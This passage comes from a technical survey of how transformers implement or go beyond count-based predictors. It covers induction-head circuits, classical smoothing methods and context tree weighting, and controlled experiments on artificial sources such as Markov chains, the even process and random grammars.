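As the match weight grows, the three non-matching positions contribute less, and the prediction approaches the exact frequencies after A: 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A. With a match weight of 1, matching makes no difference, and the circuit returns the overall frequencies in the table: 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C.

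Any match weight between these extremes gives a blend. To see why, we can split each matching position's weight of 4 into 1 + 3. All six positions then have a weight of 1, which gives the overall frequencies a total weight of 6. The three matching positions have an extra 3 each, which gives the order-1 frequencies a total weight of 9. The prediction is exactly 9/15 of the order-1 frequencies plus 6/15 of the overall frequencies, so B gets 9/15 × 2/3 + 6/15 × 1/3 = 8/15.

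The same trick works for longer contexts. With k = 2 and a weight of 4 per agreement, a full match has weight 16, which splits into 1 + 3 + 3 + 9. One unit goes to the overall frequencies, 3 to the counts for the last token, 3 to the counts for the token before it, and 9 to the counts for the pair. The counts for the older token alone resemble PAQ's contexts that skip a byte. In general, if every agreement has weight e^β and γ = e^β − 1, contexts of i tokens receive the share

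λ_i = γ^i K_i / (K₀ + γK₁ + … + γ^k K_k),

where K_i is the number of matches, added up over every way of choosing i of the k tokens.

### Three older ways to smooth counts

Exact counting, like infini-gram, gives probability zero to any token that has not yet followed the current context. Speech and language researchers faced this problem decades before transformers, and Chen and Goodman's *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* compares many of their remedies. D'Angelo and colleagues relate the circuit to add-α smoothing, Jelinek-Mercer interpolation and Katz back-off.

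Add-α smoothing pretends that every token has followed the context α more times than it really has. If token m has followed it n(m) times out of n, and the vocabulary has V tokens,

p(m) = (n(m) + α) / (n + αV).

Laplace's rule is add-α smoothing with α = 1, and context tree weighting's (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1) is the case α = 1/2 with two symbols. The circuit can do this smoothing with a start-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the text. D'Angelo and colleagues give this marker an embedding with an equal share of every token, so attending to it adds the same amount to each. If the match weight is very large and the marker has the weight of αV exact matches, the circuit computes add-α smoothing. In the seven-token example with α = 1, the marker counts as three extra matches, one for each symbol. The method suits small alphabets better than language, because with 50,000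 tokens and α = 1, a context seen three times would have 50,000 imaginary observations added to its three real ones.

Jelinek-Mercer interpolation gives each context length its own weight:

p(m) = λ₀p₀(m) + λ₁p₁(m) + … + λ_k p_k(m),

where p_i uses the exact counts for the last i tokens and the λs add up to 1. The modeller fixes the λs in advance, often by tuning them on separate text. Setting λ₁ to 3/5 would reproduce the circuit's answer in the example. The circuit, however, adjusts its shares to the text. Had only one of the six positions matched, the order-1 counts would have had 3 units against 6, a share of 1/3. Had none matched, their share would have been zero.

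This adjustment is limited, because the share depends on the fraction of positions that match, not on their number. If the example went on for 7,000 tokens in the same proportions, the order-1 counts would rest on thousands of observations and still get a share of only 3/5. To predict well, the circuit needs a match weight that grows with the length of the text. D'Angelo and colleagues give an approximate formula for this weight when add-α smoothing is optimal. With k = 2, five symbols and α = 1, the weight is about 8 per agreement for a text of 64 tokens and about 85 for one of 1,024. A language model has to predict at every length with one set of parameters, so it would need some further mechanism to sharpen its attention as the text gets longer.

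Katz back-off, as *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* describes it, takes a little off each count and gives the freed probability to tokens that have never followed the context:

p(m | context) = d(n(m)) / n if n(m) > 0, and c × p(m | shorter context) otherwise.

Here d(n(m)) is the reduced count, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. PPM's escapes serve the same purpose. The table shows each method applied to the seven-token example. For Katz, it takes half off every count, although Katz's own reductions vary with the count.

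| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Exact matching | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Circuit with match weight 4 | 3/15 | 8/15 | 4/15 |
| Add-α with α = 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Katz, half off each count | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

D'Angelo and colleagues compare Katz back-off to the circuit with very large match weights, because both use the longest match available. However, the circuit's rule is closer to infini-gram's than to Katz's. It uses a shorter context only when the full one has never occurred, and it reserves no probability for new continuations, so exact matching gives A zero probability.

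The circuit also does not implement Kneser-Ney smoothing. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports that the interpolated version, or small variations on it, beats all other classical smoothing methods. For its short-context estimates, Kneser-Ney counts how many different contexts a word has followed. "Francisco" may be common, but it nearly always follows "San", so Kneser-Ney gives it little probability after other words. The induction circuit adds weight for every occurrence, so it would overrate "Francisco", as plain interpolation does.

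### Whether training produces the circuit

D'Angelo and colleagues trained three kinds of two-layer network on random order-2 Markov chains over five symbols, with a new chain for every sequence. In the first, the construction set all the weights except the match weights. The second was a simplified attention-only transformer that keeps each layer's output in a separate slot, making it easier to interpret. The third was a standard transformer with feed-forward layers and embeddings of 64 numbers. Training ran for a million steps, and the loss covered only the final token of each sequence.

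In one kind of data, every two-symbol context had its own independent probabilities, so partial matches carried no information and add-one smoothing was the best possible predictor. Exact counting did badly on short sequences. Without a start-of-sequence token, the trained network spread some attention over partial matches and came close to the optimum. With the token, it attended to exact matches and the token instead. The network seems to have used partial matches as a rough substitute for the imaginary counts that smoothing adds, and the token as a better one.

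The other kind of data was more like language, because contexts ending in the same symbol had related probabilities. The three networks did about equally well on it, and all clearly beat add-α smoothing at every α tested. The constructed network did this with only two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂.

The attention patterns of the standard transformer and the simplified network also agreed. In the standard transformer, one first-layer head looked one position back and the other looked two back. The second-layer head attended to both full and partial matches, even when it had a start-of-sequence token. In the simplified network, training made β₁ larger than β₂, so a match on the most recent symbol counted for more, which fits how the researchers generated the data.

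Two facts make some of the agreement less surprising. First, the researchers set the first-layer heads of the simplified network without a start-of-sequence token to the copying pattern before training. That comparison therefore shows that training keeps the copying heads, but it doesn't show whether training would discover them. Second, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) had already reported that trained attention matched the construction for order-1 chains.

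### Longer contexts with fewer heads

A circuit with one copying head for every token of context needs more heads as the context grows. Rajaraman and colleagues found two ways to count exactly without a head for each token. The first uses more layers. Each layer combines the information at one position with the information at an earlier position, so the window doubles with every layer. Four such layers gather information from sixteen tokens, and a fifth does the matching.

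The other way needs only three layers with one head each, for any order. It encodes a whole context as a single weighted average and relies on layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each list of numbers.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to two layers with one head each. It uses a weighted average of the context in which each token has three times the weight of the token after it. For k = 2, the context "A B" becomes 3/4 A and 1/4 B, while "B A" becomes 1/4 A and 3/4 B, so the average records both the tokens and their order. The first attention layer computes this average for the tokens before each position. The feed-forward network then removes the oldest token and adds the current one, which gives a second average for the context ending at that position. The second attention layer attends to earlier positions whose first average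 matches the current position's second average.

This is an elegant way to count exact matches, but it blends contexts poorly. The second layer scores contexts by the cosine of the angle between their averages. If the current context is "A B", an exact match scores 1, "A C" scores 0.9 and "C B" scores 0.1. Softer attention would therefore favour contexts that share the older token, whereas D'Angelo and colleagues' networks learned to favour those that share the newer one, which is usually more helpful in language. With a context of 20 tokens, the oldest would also have more than a billion times the weight of the newest, so the proof allows the precision of the parameters to grow with k. Still, Ekbote and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network trained on order-3 chains, where first-layer attention increased up to the third token back and then dropped to zero.

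### Context tree weighting

In all these constructions, the designer knows the order of the chain. Context tree weighting does not, and has to judge from the text how far back to look. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *Transformers Learn Variable-order Markov Chains in-Context*, began by rewriting its recursion as an ordinary blend:

p(m) = ω₀p₀(m) + ω₁p₁(m) + … + ω_D p_D(m),

where p_i is the add-α prediction from the last i tokens and D is the greatest depth allowed. For the text 0101, preceded by a 1, the weights are the 1/7 and 6/7 by which context tree weighting mixes its unsplit and split predictors.

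These weights are harder to compute than the induction circuit's shares because they depend on how well each way of splitting the text would have predicted all of it so far, including the parts where the context differed from the current one. For example, the text 0101 ends in a 1, but the weight of 6/7 also depends on what has followed the 0s.

The construction needs D + 2 layers. The first copies the preceding tokens to each position, and the second gathers the next-token proportions for every context length. Attention returns averages, not counts, but the counts matter because 200 out of 300 is much stronger evidence than 2 out of 3. The second layer therefore also records which tokens tend to come before each context, and a feed-forward network multiplies the proportions together to recover the counts. In the sequence A B A C A B A, half of the first six tokens are A, and B follows two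 thirds of those As, so B has followed A 6 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 2 times. The remaining D layers work up the tree one level at a time.

| Construction | Predictor | Layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo and colleagues | blended counts up to order k | 2 | k, then 1 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, attention only | exact order-k counts | 2 | k, then 1 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, attention only | exact order-k counts | grows with log k | 1 per layer |
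| Rajaraman and colleagues, with layer normalization | exact order-k counts | 3 | 1 per layer |
| Ekbote and colleagues | exact order-k counts | 2 | 1 per layer |
| Zhou and colleagues | context tree weighting to depth D | D + 2 | D, then D + 1, then 1 per symbol in each later layer |

One head per symbol is practical for an alphabet of three, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 heads in each of those later layers, so Zhou and colleagues' construction is hardly realistic for text. They also mention a two-layer alternative, whose number of heads multiplies with every extra token of context, and rightly reject it as unrealistic for large models. The two-layer network in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) has a similar problem. It uses one second-layer head per vocabulary token to compute the full table of order-1 proportions, and would need the square of that number for order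 2.

For sequences made from three symbols, with contexts of up to five tokens, the construction needs seven layers, but trained networks seem to need far fewer. Zhou and colleagues' trained networks came close to context tree weighting with two layers and gained little beyond four, so they cannot have been carrying out the seven-layer procedure. A feed-forward network probably learns to estimate the blending weights directly from the counts. To test this, the researchers built the copying and counting steps by hand and trained only the feed-forward network and the output layer. This model performed much like an ordinary two-layer transformer, but it did worse when they gave it only the proportions instead of the counts.

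### From possible circuits to real models

A proof that some choice of weights computes an estimator does not show that training will find those weights. Ekbote and colleagues prove that training does find them for order-1 chains, but only in a reduced network where gradient descent adjusts the first layer's position scores and then a single attention strength, and they assume that everything else is already close to its best setting. Conversely, Rajaraman and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head networks that learned order-4 chains when no known construction explained how. The proof that two single-head layers are enough came a year later.

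The symbols in these random chains are arbitrary labels, so swapping A and B throughout would change nothing. D'Angelo and colleagues show that when training on such data starts from a suitably symmetric point, the circuit can learn only to check whether two tokens are the same. In natural text, words such as "vet" and "doctor" have related meanings, and the same second-layer comparison could learn to count one as a partial match for the other. The circuit would then share statistics between similar contexts, in addition to matching and blending contexts. Its match weights would in effect become a table of similarities between tokens, which has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. It is doubtful whether a mixture with such a table still has a simple rule.

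The proofs also simplify the last step by treating the second-layer head's average directly as a set of probabilities. A standard language model instead adds up the contributions of all its heads and feed-forward networks, then exponentiates the resulting scores. Because adding scores has the effect of multiplying probabilities, a real model with several of these circuits might combine them more as PAQ does, on a logarithmic scale, than by Jelinek-Mercer's weighted average.

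A network that can run this circuit may also run other computations, such as the character count that Claude keeps to predict line breaks. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared trained transformers with the best possible predictor for several artificial sources and found gaps below 0.01 bits per token for the largest models. They caution that matching the optimal predictor's loss does not establish that a network carries out the same computation. Their largest network had 26 million parameters, and their sources had at most 64 symbols.

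## Controlled experiments: small transformers trained on data with known rules

Experiments on artificial text let training set a network's weights, whereas theorists who prove what attention can compute choose them by hand. A researcher writes a short program, called the source, that produces sequences of symbols, trains an ordinary transformer on its output, and compares the network's predictions with those of simpler methods. The researcher can often easily calculate the lowest log loss that any predictor could reach on such a source, which nobody can do for English.

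### Comparing a network with the best possible predictor

If a source repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, a predictor that has identified its position in the cycle has a loss of 0 bits on the two fixed tokens and 1 bit on the random one. In the long run, no predictor can average less than 1/3 of a bit per token. If a network averages more than that, the researcher can look for a simpler predictor that makes the same mistakes.

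Researchers measure the distance between two predictors in two ways. The KL divergence is the average extra log loss from using one set of probabilities to predict tokens drawn from another. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. If a network gives three symbols probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a count-based model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total variation distance is 0.2.

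A close match between a transformer's predictions and those of a simple mechanism may not show that the transformer uses that mechanism. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any network trained close to the minimum loss must predict like the best predictor of its source, whatever its architecture. One of their sources imitates a library of two books. Half the sequences mention only Mr. Dursley and the other half only Mr. Wonka, with filler words in between. Once the name had appeared, a trained transformer confidently predicted it after every later "Mr." An induction head would do this, but so would a predictor that infers which book the sequence comes from. A recurrent network, which has no attention, also learned the task, with the same abrupt improvement during training.

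If the best predictor for a data source is a mixture, finding that a transformer trained on it resembles a mixture is mostly evidence that training worked. The finding is more informative when the best predictor is not a mixture.

### Random automata

*In-Context Language Learning* used such a source. Each sequence comes from a new random automaton, a machine with between 4 and 12 hidden states. In each state, the machine can print one of up to four symbols with equal probability, and the symbol determines the next state. A sequence contains 10 to 20 strings from the same machine. An ideal predictor would work out from the text which machines could have produced it. The researchers compared a 12-layer transformer with several alternatives over the first 100 tokens of each test sequence:

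| Compared with the transformer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram counts | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model with back-off | 0.21 |
| Automaton fitted to the text | 0.31 |
| The true source | 0.36 |

The reweighting model receives only three sets of proportions: what has followed the last two tokens, what has followed the last token, and how common each token is overall. A small network with one hidden layer turns these into a prediction. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25). In an eight-layer transformer, *In-Context Language Learning* also found an attention head that looked up what had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens, whether or not the automaton had been in the same state.

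This is good evidence for the output version of the mixture claim, because the source does not favour n-grams. The reweighting network is small enough to count as a simple rule, at least for alphabets of up to 18 symbols.

However, the distance to the true source makes the transformer look worse than it is. A hundred tokens are often too few to identify the machine, so even an ideal predictor would be some way from the truth. No efficient way to compute that ideal predictor is known, so it is unknown whether the transformer was closer to it than to the n-gram models. These networks had also trained on only 2,500 sequences, and with enough training data, transformers predicted the next token more accurately than the n-gram models did. Finally, a distance of 0.16 leaves a good deal unexplained.

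### Choosing how far back to look

*In-Context Occam's Razor* tests one part of how a mixture could set its weights. The researchers trained a transformer on a blend of order-1 and order-3 Markov chains, with a new chain for every sequence. The trained transformer used order-1 counts on sequences from order-1 chains and order-3 counts on sequences from order-3 chains. It could have used order-3 counts for both, since an order-3 chain can imitate any order-1 chain.

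With three symbols, an order-1 predictor has 3 contexts and an order-3 predictor has 27, so using order-3 counts everywhere would leave each context with about a ninth as much evidence. The researchers use Bayesian inference to explain which order the network uses. Each order is scored by the average probability that its possible chains give to the text so far. Most order-3 chains fit an order-1 text badly, which lowers the order-3 average. Context tree weighting does this calculation explicitly, so a mixture of context counts could produce the whole result.

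D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, went further and built a source that is itself a mixture. Each new token depends on just one of the last few tokens, and the source picks at random which one:

p(m) = λ₁π(m | last token) + λ₂π(m | token before it) + …

The table π, which gives the probability of each token after each other token, is the same for all sequences, but the weights λ change from one sequence to the next. A network therefore has to store π during training and estimate λ from each sequence as it reads it.

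Suppose there are two weights and a token has just appeared. If π gives it probability 0.6 after the token just before it and 0.2 after the one before that, the nearer token gets three quarters of the credit and the farther one gets one quarter. A predictor can add up these credits over the text, then exponentiate and normalize the totals to get the weights. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that this is one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent for weights that must add up to 1. PAQ's mixer also adjusts its weights by gradient steps on the log loss. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can carry out the step exactly, and trained networks matched this construction in their predictions, their attention patterns and the table they learned. Deeper networks performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

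In this experiment, a transformer learned a mixture of corpus statistics, with weights set by in-context statistics. But the best predictor for this source has exactly this form, so there were few other ways to predict the data well.

### Memorizing and generalizing

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a different mixture, made up of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing predictor. In its simplest task, each sequence is a series of balls drawn from an urn, and all the training sequences come from a fixed set of urns. The memorizing predictor has a list of those urns and weights each one by how well it explains the balls so far. The generalizing predictor allows for an urn with any contents, which in this task leads to add-one smoothing.

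For example, suppose training used two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red, and the current sequence is red, red, blue. The first urn is four times as likely as the second to have produced it. The memorizing predictor therefore gives red a probability of 4/5 × 0.8 + 1/5 × 0.2 = 0.68, while add-one smoothing gives 0.6. A network that put three quarters of its weight on memorizing and the rest on smoothing would predict red with probability 0.66.

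Wurgaft and colleagues found that a weighted average of this kind predicts a transformer's outputs almost perfectly throughout training. Their formula for the weight has three free parameters and does not use the network's internals. It trades off each predictor's fit to the training data against its complexity. A predictor that memorizes a long list of urns is complex, so networks trained on many urns tended to generalize. With a medium number of urns, networks generalized at first and later shifted to memorizing.

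A mixture of simple predictors could produce all of this in the urn task. The result isn't evidence about context length, because the order of the balls carries no information. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks, linear regression and classification. In regression, the generalizing predictor estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from noisy examples, which no table of symbol counts can do. Their work supports the broader idea that a network's behaviour can be a blend of a few strategies, but it doesn't show that those strategies are the ones compressors use.

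### When contexts have something in common

All the tasks so far required the network to learn something new from each sequence. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) instead trained each network on 50,000 strings from one fixed n-gram source, so the relevant counts were counts over the whole training set. In some sources, every context had its own arbitrary next-symbol probabilities. In others, the probabilities came from a formula whose parameters were shared by all contexts, so similar contexts had similar continuations.

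The next table gives each method's KL divergence from the true source (lower is better). The neural n-gram model, an old design, learns a vector for each symbol and feeds the vectors for the last n − 1 symbols into a feed-forward network.

| Source | Smoothed counts | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram, 8 symbols, nothing shared | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| 6-gram, 16 symbols, nothing shared | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
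| 6-gram, 16 symbols, shared parameters | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 8-gram, 64 symbols, shared parameters | 25.7 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 12-gram, 256 symbols, shared parameters | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

A 6-gram source over 8 symbols has 32,768 contexts, and when they share nothing, a model must learn each one separately. Smoothed counts handled this well, but the transformer did very badly. A transformer that had learned a good table of counts with back-off would have come close to the counting methods. GPT-J's predictions improve with infini-gram's counts, which suggests a similar weakness in a full language model, though Svete and colleagues' networks were much smaller.

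On sources with shared parameters, smoothing stayed slightly ahead of transformers at orders 4 and 6 but fell far behind at orders 8 and 12. Plain context counts could not have produced the transformers' scores on those longer contexts. Sharing statistics between similar contexts could, since the neural n-gram model does roughly that and beat the transformer on every source with shared parameters. So for these sources, the advantage over counting comes from learning which contexts are alike, which doesn't require attention.

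Feder and Urbanke designed sources that make sharing evidence harder. In one of them, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair, like the suit and rank of a playing card. The two halves of the pair change independently, and the assignment of symbols to pairs is new in every sequence. A predictor that discovers the pairs can pool its evidence. After 1,024 tokens, ordinary smoothed counts used 0.124 more bits per token than a predictor with the true probabilities. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than the counts, with an excess of 0.143 and 0.134 bits. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, close to the best possible score of 0.038.

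Mixing in longer contexts would not help a count-based predictor match the networks, because each token in this source depends only on the one before it. The eight-layer networks must have shared information between similar symbols in some way. A fixed list of similar symbols would not have been enough, because the similarities change with every sequence.

In another test, all contexts shared an underlying preference for the same tokens, but each context modified it strongly. Feder and Urbanke examined predictions made right after a token's first appearance, when there were no counts of what follows it. After 64 tokens, a predictor that fell back on overall token frequencies lost 0.211 bits more than the best predictor, while the transformer lost only 0.012 bits more. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which counts how many different contexts a token has followed, might recover some of that difference.

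In the most telling test, the symbol pairings stayed fixed throughout training. Feder and Urbanke then scrambled the symbols, so that the two halves of each pair no longer changed independently. They calculated that a predictor that always assumed the old pairings would have an excess loss of 2.237 bits per token, however much text it saw. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss was 2.309 bits per token for the transformer and 2.299 for that predictor. The scrambled source was still an order-1 chain, so a predictor based on simple counts would eventually have learned it. The transformer apparently had no such predictor to fall back on.

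### The even process

The even process, a source with two hidden states, clearly shows the limits of counting. In state A it tosses a coin. On heads it prints 0 and stays in A, and on tails it prints 1 and moves to B. In state B it always prints 1 and returns to A, so the number of 1s between any two 0s is even. After 011 the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after 0111 it must be 1.

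To predict this source, it is enough to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, which takes one bit of memory. A predictor that counts what followed the last k tokens does well as long as one of those tokens is a 0. If all of them are 1s, it cannot tell which state the source is in. The following table works out the cost:

| Tokens of context | Chance that all are 1s | Extra loss, bits per token | Possible contexts |
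|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.126 | 4 |
| 10 | 1/32 | 0.0079 | 232 |
| 20 | 1/1,024 | 0.00025 | 28,656 |

The extra loss halves with every two tokens of context but never reaches zero. Context tree weighting handles this source much better than fixed-length counting because it can stop at the most recent 0, which leaves it 21 contexts to learn instead of 28,656. It still has to learn each run length separately, so seeing that a 1 always follows 0111 doesn't help it predict what follows 011111.

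In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, Shalizi uses the even process to argue that a language model with a fixed maximum context can never switch to the compact, one-bit description of that process. More data and a larger model would only add more special rules for longer contexts. Shalizi doesn't know what this means in practice and would like someone to investigate.

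The argument seems right about text that has left the context window, but not about text inside it. A maximum context limits only which tokens a network can use, so the network could in principle apply a single odd-or-even rule to all the tokens in the window.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on the even process, which generates binary sequences whose runs of 1s between 0s have even length. The loss at each position converged to the theoretical minimum. A transformer could reach this minimum with either a parity rule or a complete set of memorized run-length rules, because both give the same predictions on sequences of the training length. Testing on runs of 1s longer than any in training would distinguish the two, because only the parity rule would carry over.

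A limited context hurts prediction less for many other sources with hidden states. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) shows that prediction from a finite window can come close to prediction from the full history. Its bounds are stronger for sources with filter stability, meaning that observers who start with different guesses about the hidden state come to agree as they see the same tokens. Low loss alone is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks hidden states.

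### Beliefs about hidden states

An ideal predictor for such a source keeps a probability for each hidden state, called a belief, and updates it after every token. For the even process, it starts with a probability of 2/3 for state A. If the first token is a 1, that probability falls to 1/2, and a second 1 brings it back to 2/3. After any 0, the state is certainly A.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these beliefs inside trained networks. One of their sources has three hidden states, so a belief is a set of three probabilities, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that occur form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the map's output reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to a fifth of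 the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the pattern disappeared.

Another of their sources generates two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but a predictor still has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Different beliefs can therefore lead to the same next-token probabilities. The researchers measured the distances between the network's internal states for pairs of texts. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%.

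Given enough data, context counts could match the outputs approximately for the first source and nearly exactly for the second. But there is no reason to expect this internal arrangement from a mixture of counts. A table of next-token frequencies would not group texts by their shared implications for tokens beyond the next one.

Still, finding information in a network does not prove that the network uses it to predict. *In-Context Language Learning* found that whether two positions shared a hidden state of the automaton could be determined from a transformer's internal states, yet transformers in that study predicted much like n-gram models. The fractal is stronger evidence because the map is linear and theory specified the shape in advance. To show that the network uses the beliefs, researchers would have to alter them and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

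Ray, Riechers and Shai extended the work to a nonergodic source, one that picks one of several processes at the start of each sequence and never switches. They used two versions of the three-state process, so the ideal belief has six parts, one for each state of each version. If the first process has probability 0.8 and its states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three parts are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over the states of the other process. A linear map recovered these beliefs from the trained network with an R² of about 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² for an untrained network was about 0.45, so part of the fit comes from the raw text and the network's structure. The geometry was cleanest when the network started training with small weights.

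The best prediction is a weighted average over two processes, with weights that depend on the text, so it is a mixture in the ordinary statistical sense. However, its components track hidden states instead of counting contexts. A finding that a language model "mixes predictors" would therefore support the claim that it mixes simple compression mechanisms only if those predictors count contexts.

### From three-token counts to whole sentences

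Language also has nested structure. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys", even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) studied how transformers learn this kind of structure from a small random grammar.

The grammar starts with one symbol and replaces it with two or three others, then does the same to each new symbol, for three rounds in all. The replacements form a tree with one of 1,872 possible shapes, and the resulting sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens. The transformer had to predict the last token of a sentence. The test used only sentences in which every replacement produced three symbols. About one in 8,000 training sentences had this shape, but around 10^16 different sentences can have it.

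The loss fell in stages, with long plateaus between them. On the first plateau, the network predicted from the last two or three tokens. It could not distinguish cases where the last three tokens formed a single three-way branch from cases where the last two formed their own branch next to an unrelated token. Parley's formula gives a loss of about 1.75 bits for a predictor with this limitation. The network's loss stayed near that value and then dropped to about 1 bit, the loss of a predictor given that the branch is three-way. As the loss dropped, linear probes began to detect the hidden symbol above the preceding group of three tokens. Recognizing that group as a unit lets the network determine how to divide up the end of the sentence.

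In the later stages, the loss matched that of the inside-outside algorithm, first for the lower levels of the tree and then for the whole tree. This algorithm is optimal for the task. Its inside pass works up from short stretches of text to long ones, calculating the probability that a given grammar symbol would produce each stretch. The outside pass then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out groupings that looked possible locally.

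The network's layers followed a similar order. In transformers with 6 and 12 layers, information about the highest hidden symbol was available from around the middle layer, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction. During the early plateaus, only the first few layers contributed to the prediction. Three-layer networks never reached the best loss, even after long training.

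A mixture of context counts could produce the first plateau, and it could probably produce the next if it had a suitable way of choosing between two and three tokens of context. It could not produce the last, because almost no long context in the test could have occurred in training. By the final checkpoint, the network had been trained on about 270 million sentences, of which only some 33,000 had the test shape. A predictor could share statistics between sentences with the same grammatical structure, but it would have to parse sentences first to find which ones match, so all the difficulty would be in measuring similarity.

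Parley trained the networks only on the last token of each sentence, which has the most context. Ordinary language-model training covers every token, including many that depend mainly on their neighbours. The experiment also used only one set of grammar parameters, with 8 symbols at each level. It shows that a transformer can move from n-gram statistics to something much like parsing during training, but it doesn't show how often this happens when the training data is English.

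### Combining two facts

Although transformers can learn to parse, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a task where ordinary transformers do not learn a computation that would lower the loss. The training text contains single facts, such as "the mother of Ada is Beth" and "the birthplace of Beth is Cork", along with sentences that combine two facts without mentioning Beth, such as "the birthplace of the mother of Ada is Cork". The actual text used abstract tokens instead of names.

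The facts form two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The training data included every individual fact from both worlds, but sentences that combined facts from only one. The test questions required combining facts from the other world. A standard eight-layer transformer and two looped transformers, which run the same layers twice, each answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly.

A mixture of context counts would fail the same test, because "the birthplace of the mother of" is never followed by anyone from the second world in the training text, and shorter contexts suggest only common birthplaces. The mixture claim therefore predicts the ordinary transformers' failure. The eight-layer network's failure also has a more mundane explanation. Its later layers can't reuse the facts stored in its earlier layers, so they would need their own copy of every fact, and storing copies of the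 second world's facts wouldn't improve predictions on the training text.

Zhang and Chen then built looped transformers that turn the result of the first pass back into a token embedding, so the second pass receives "Beth" in the same form as if it had come from the text. When trained only on the answers, two of the three versions got nearly every question right. With ordinary next-token training, the best version reached an average peak of 78% and then got worse, although it could still recall both facts. Averaging context counts could not reach these scores, because the second lookup depends on the result of the first. A model that writes out the intermediate step avoids the problem, because "the mother of Ada is Beth" puts Beth into the context and leaves only one fact to recall.

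### From artificial sources to English

These experiments are best at showing what next-token training can produce. Parley's networks show that a transformer trained to predict tokens can do more than blend context counts, but we can't infer from this how much of the log loss on English depends on such computations. PPM compresses Wikipedia well using only short contexts, so parsing and similar computations may matter for a fairly small share of the bits, though that share could still account for most of the difference between a good compressor and a good language model.

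The results are also hard to transfer to models trained on English, because they depend on the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues made the same kind of network memorize instead of generalize by using fewer urns or training for longer. Riechers and colleagues trained a network on many biased coins and then showed it a fair one. Its loss rose at first, because the early flips looked like evidence of a bias. In both cases, the network's response to a sequence depended on its training data as a whole. English training data contains a vast number of overlapping sources, some memorized and others seen once, and no artificial source comes close to reproducing that mixture.

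A few findings do have counterparts in full language models. Early in training, those models also predict much like short n-gram models. *In-Context Occam's Razor* gave GPT-4 bit-string examples that fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits", and GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule. This resembles the small transformers' preference for order-1 counts, but preferring simple rules is a much less specific property than mixing contexts.

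Feder and Urbanke suggest that their tests could be adapted for language models. For example, a model should keep making errors that reflect its training data when it reads very different text, however long the prompt. They also expect the comparison to fail where the training data are not fresh samples from a stable family of sources. Nobody can specify such a family for English, so researchers who study full language models have to choose simple alternatives and measure how closely each one fits, without knowing the best possible score.

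## Fitting the outputs of trained language models with simple statistics

The largest attempt to fit full language models with simple statistics is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, which James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen published in October 2025. They report that three simple properties of a word and its context explain up to 98% of the variance in language models' log probabilities for words. That figure comes from an early point in training, and the fit gets worse afterwards, so it doesn't settle whether a mixture of simple mechanisms can explain the outputs of finished models.

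### Three predictors and 1,418 models

Michaelov and colleagues examined 1,418 copies of language models, each saved at one point in training. Most come from Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers released copies from throughout training. Others come from 18 small models that the researchers trained themselves. Twelve of these use Mamba or RWKV, architectures that carry a running memory forward instead of using attention as transformers do.

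The test used about 78,000 words, each the last word of a different unfinished sentence from the web. The researchers calculated three things for each word.

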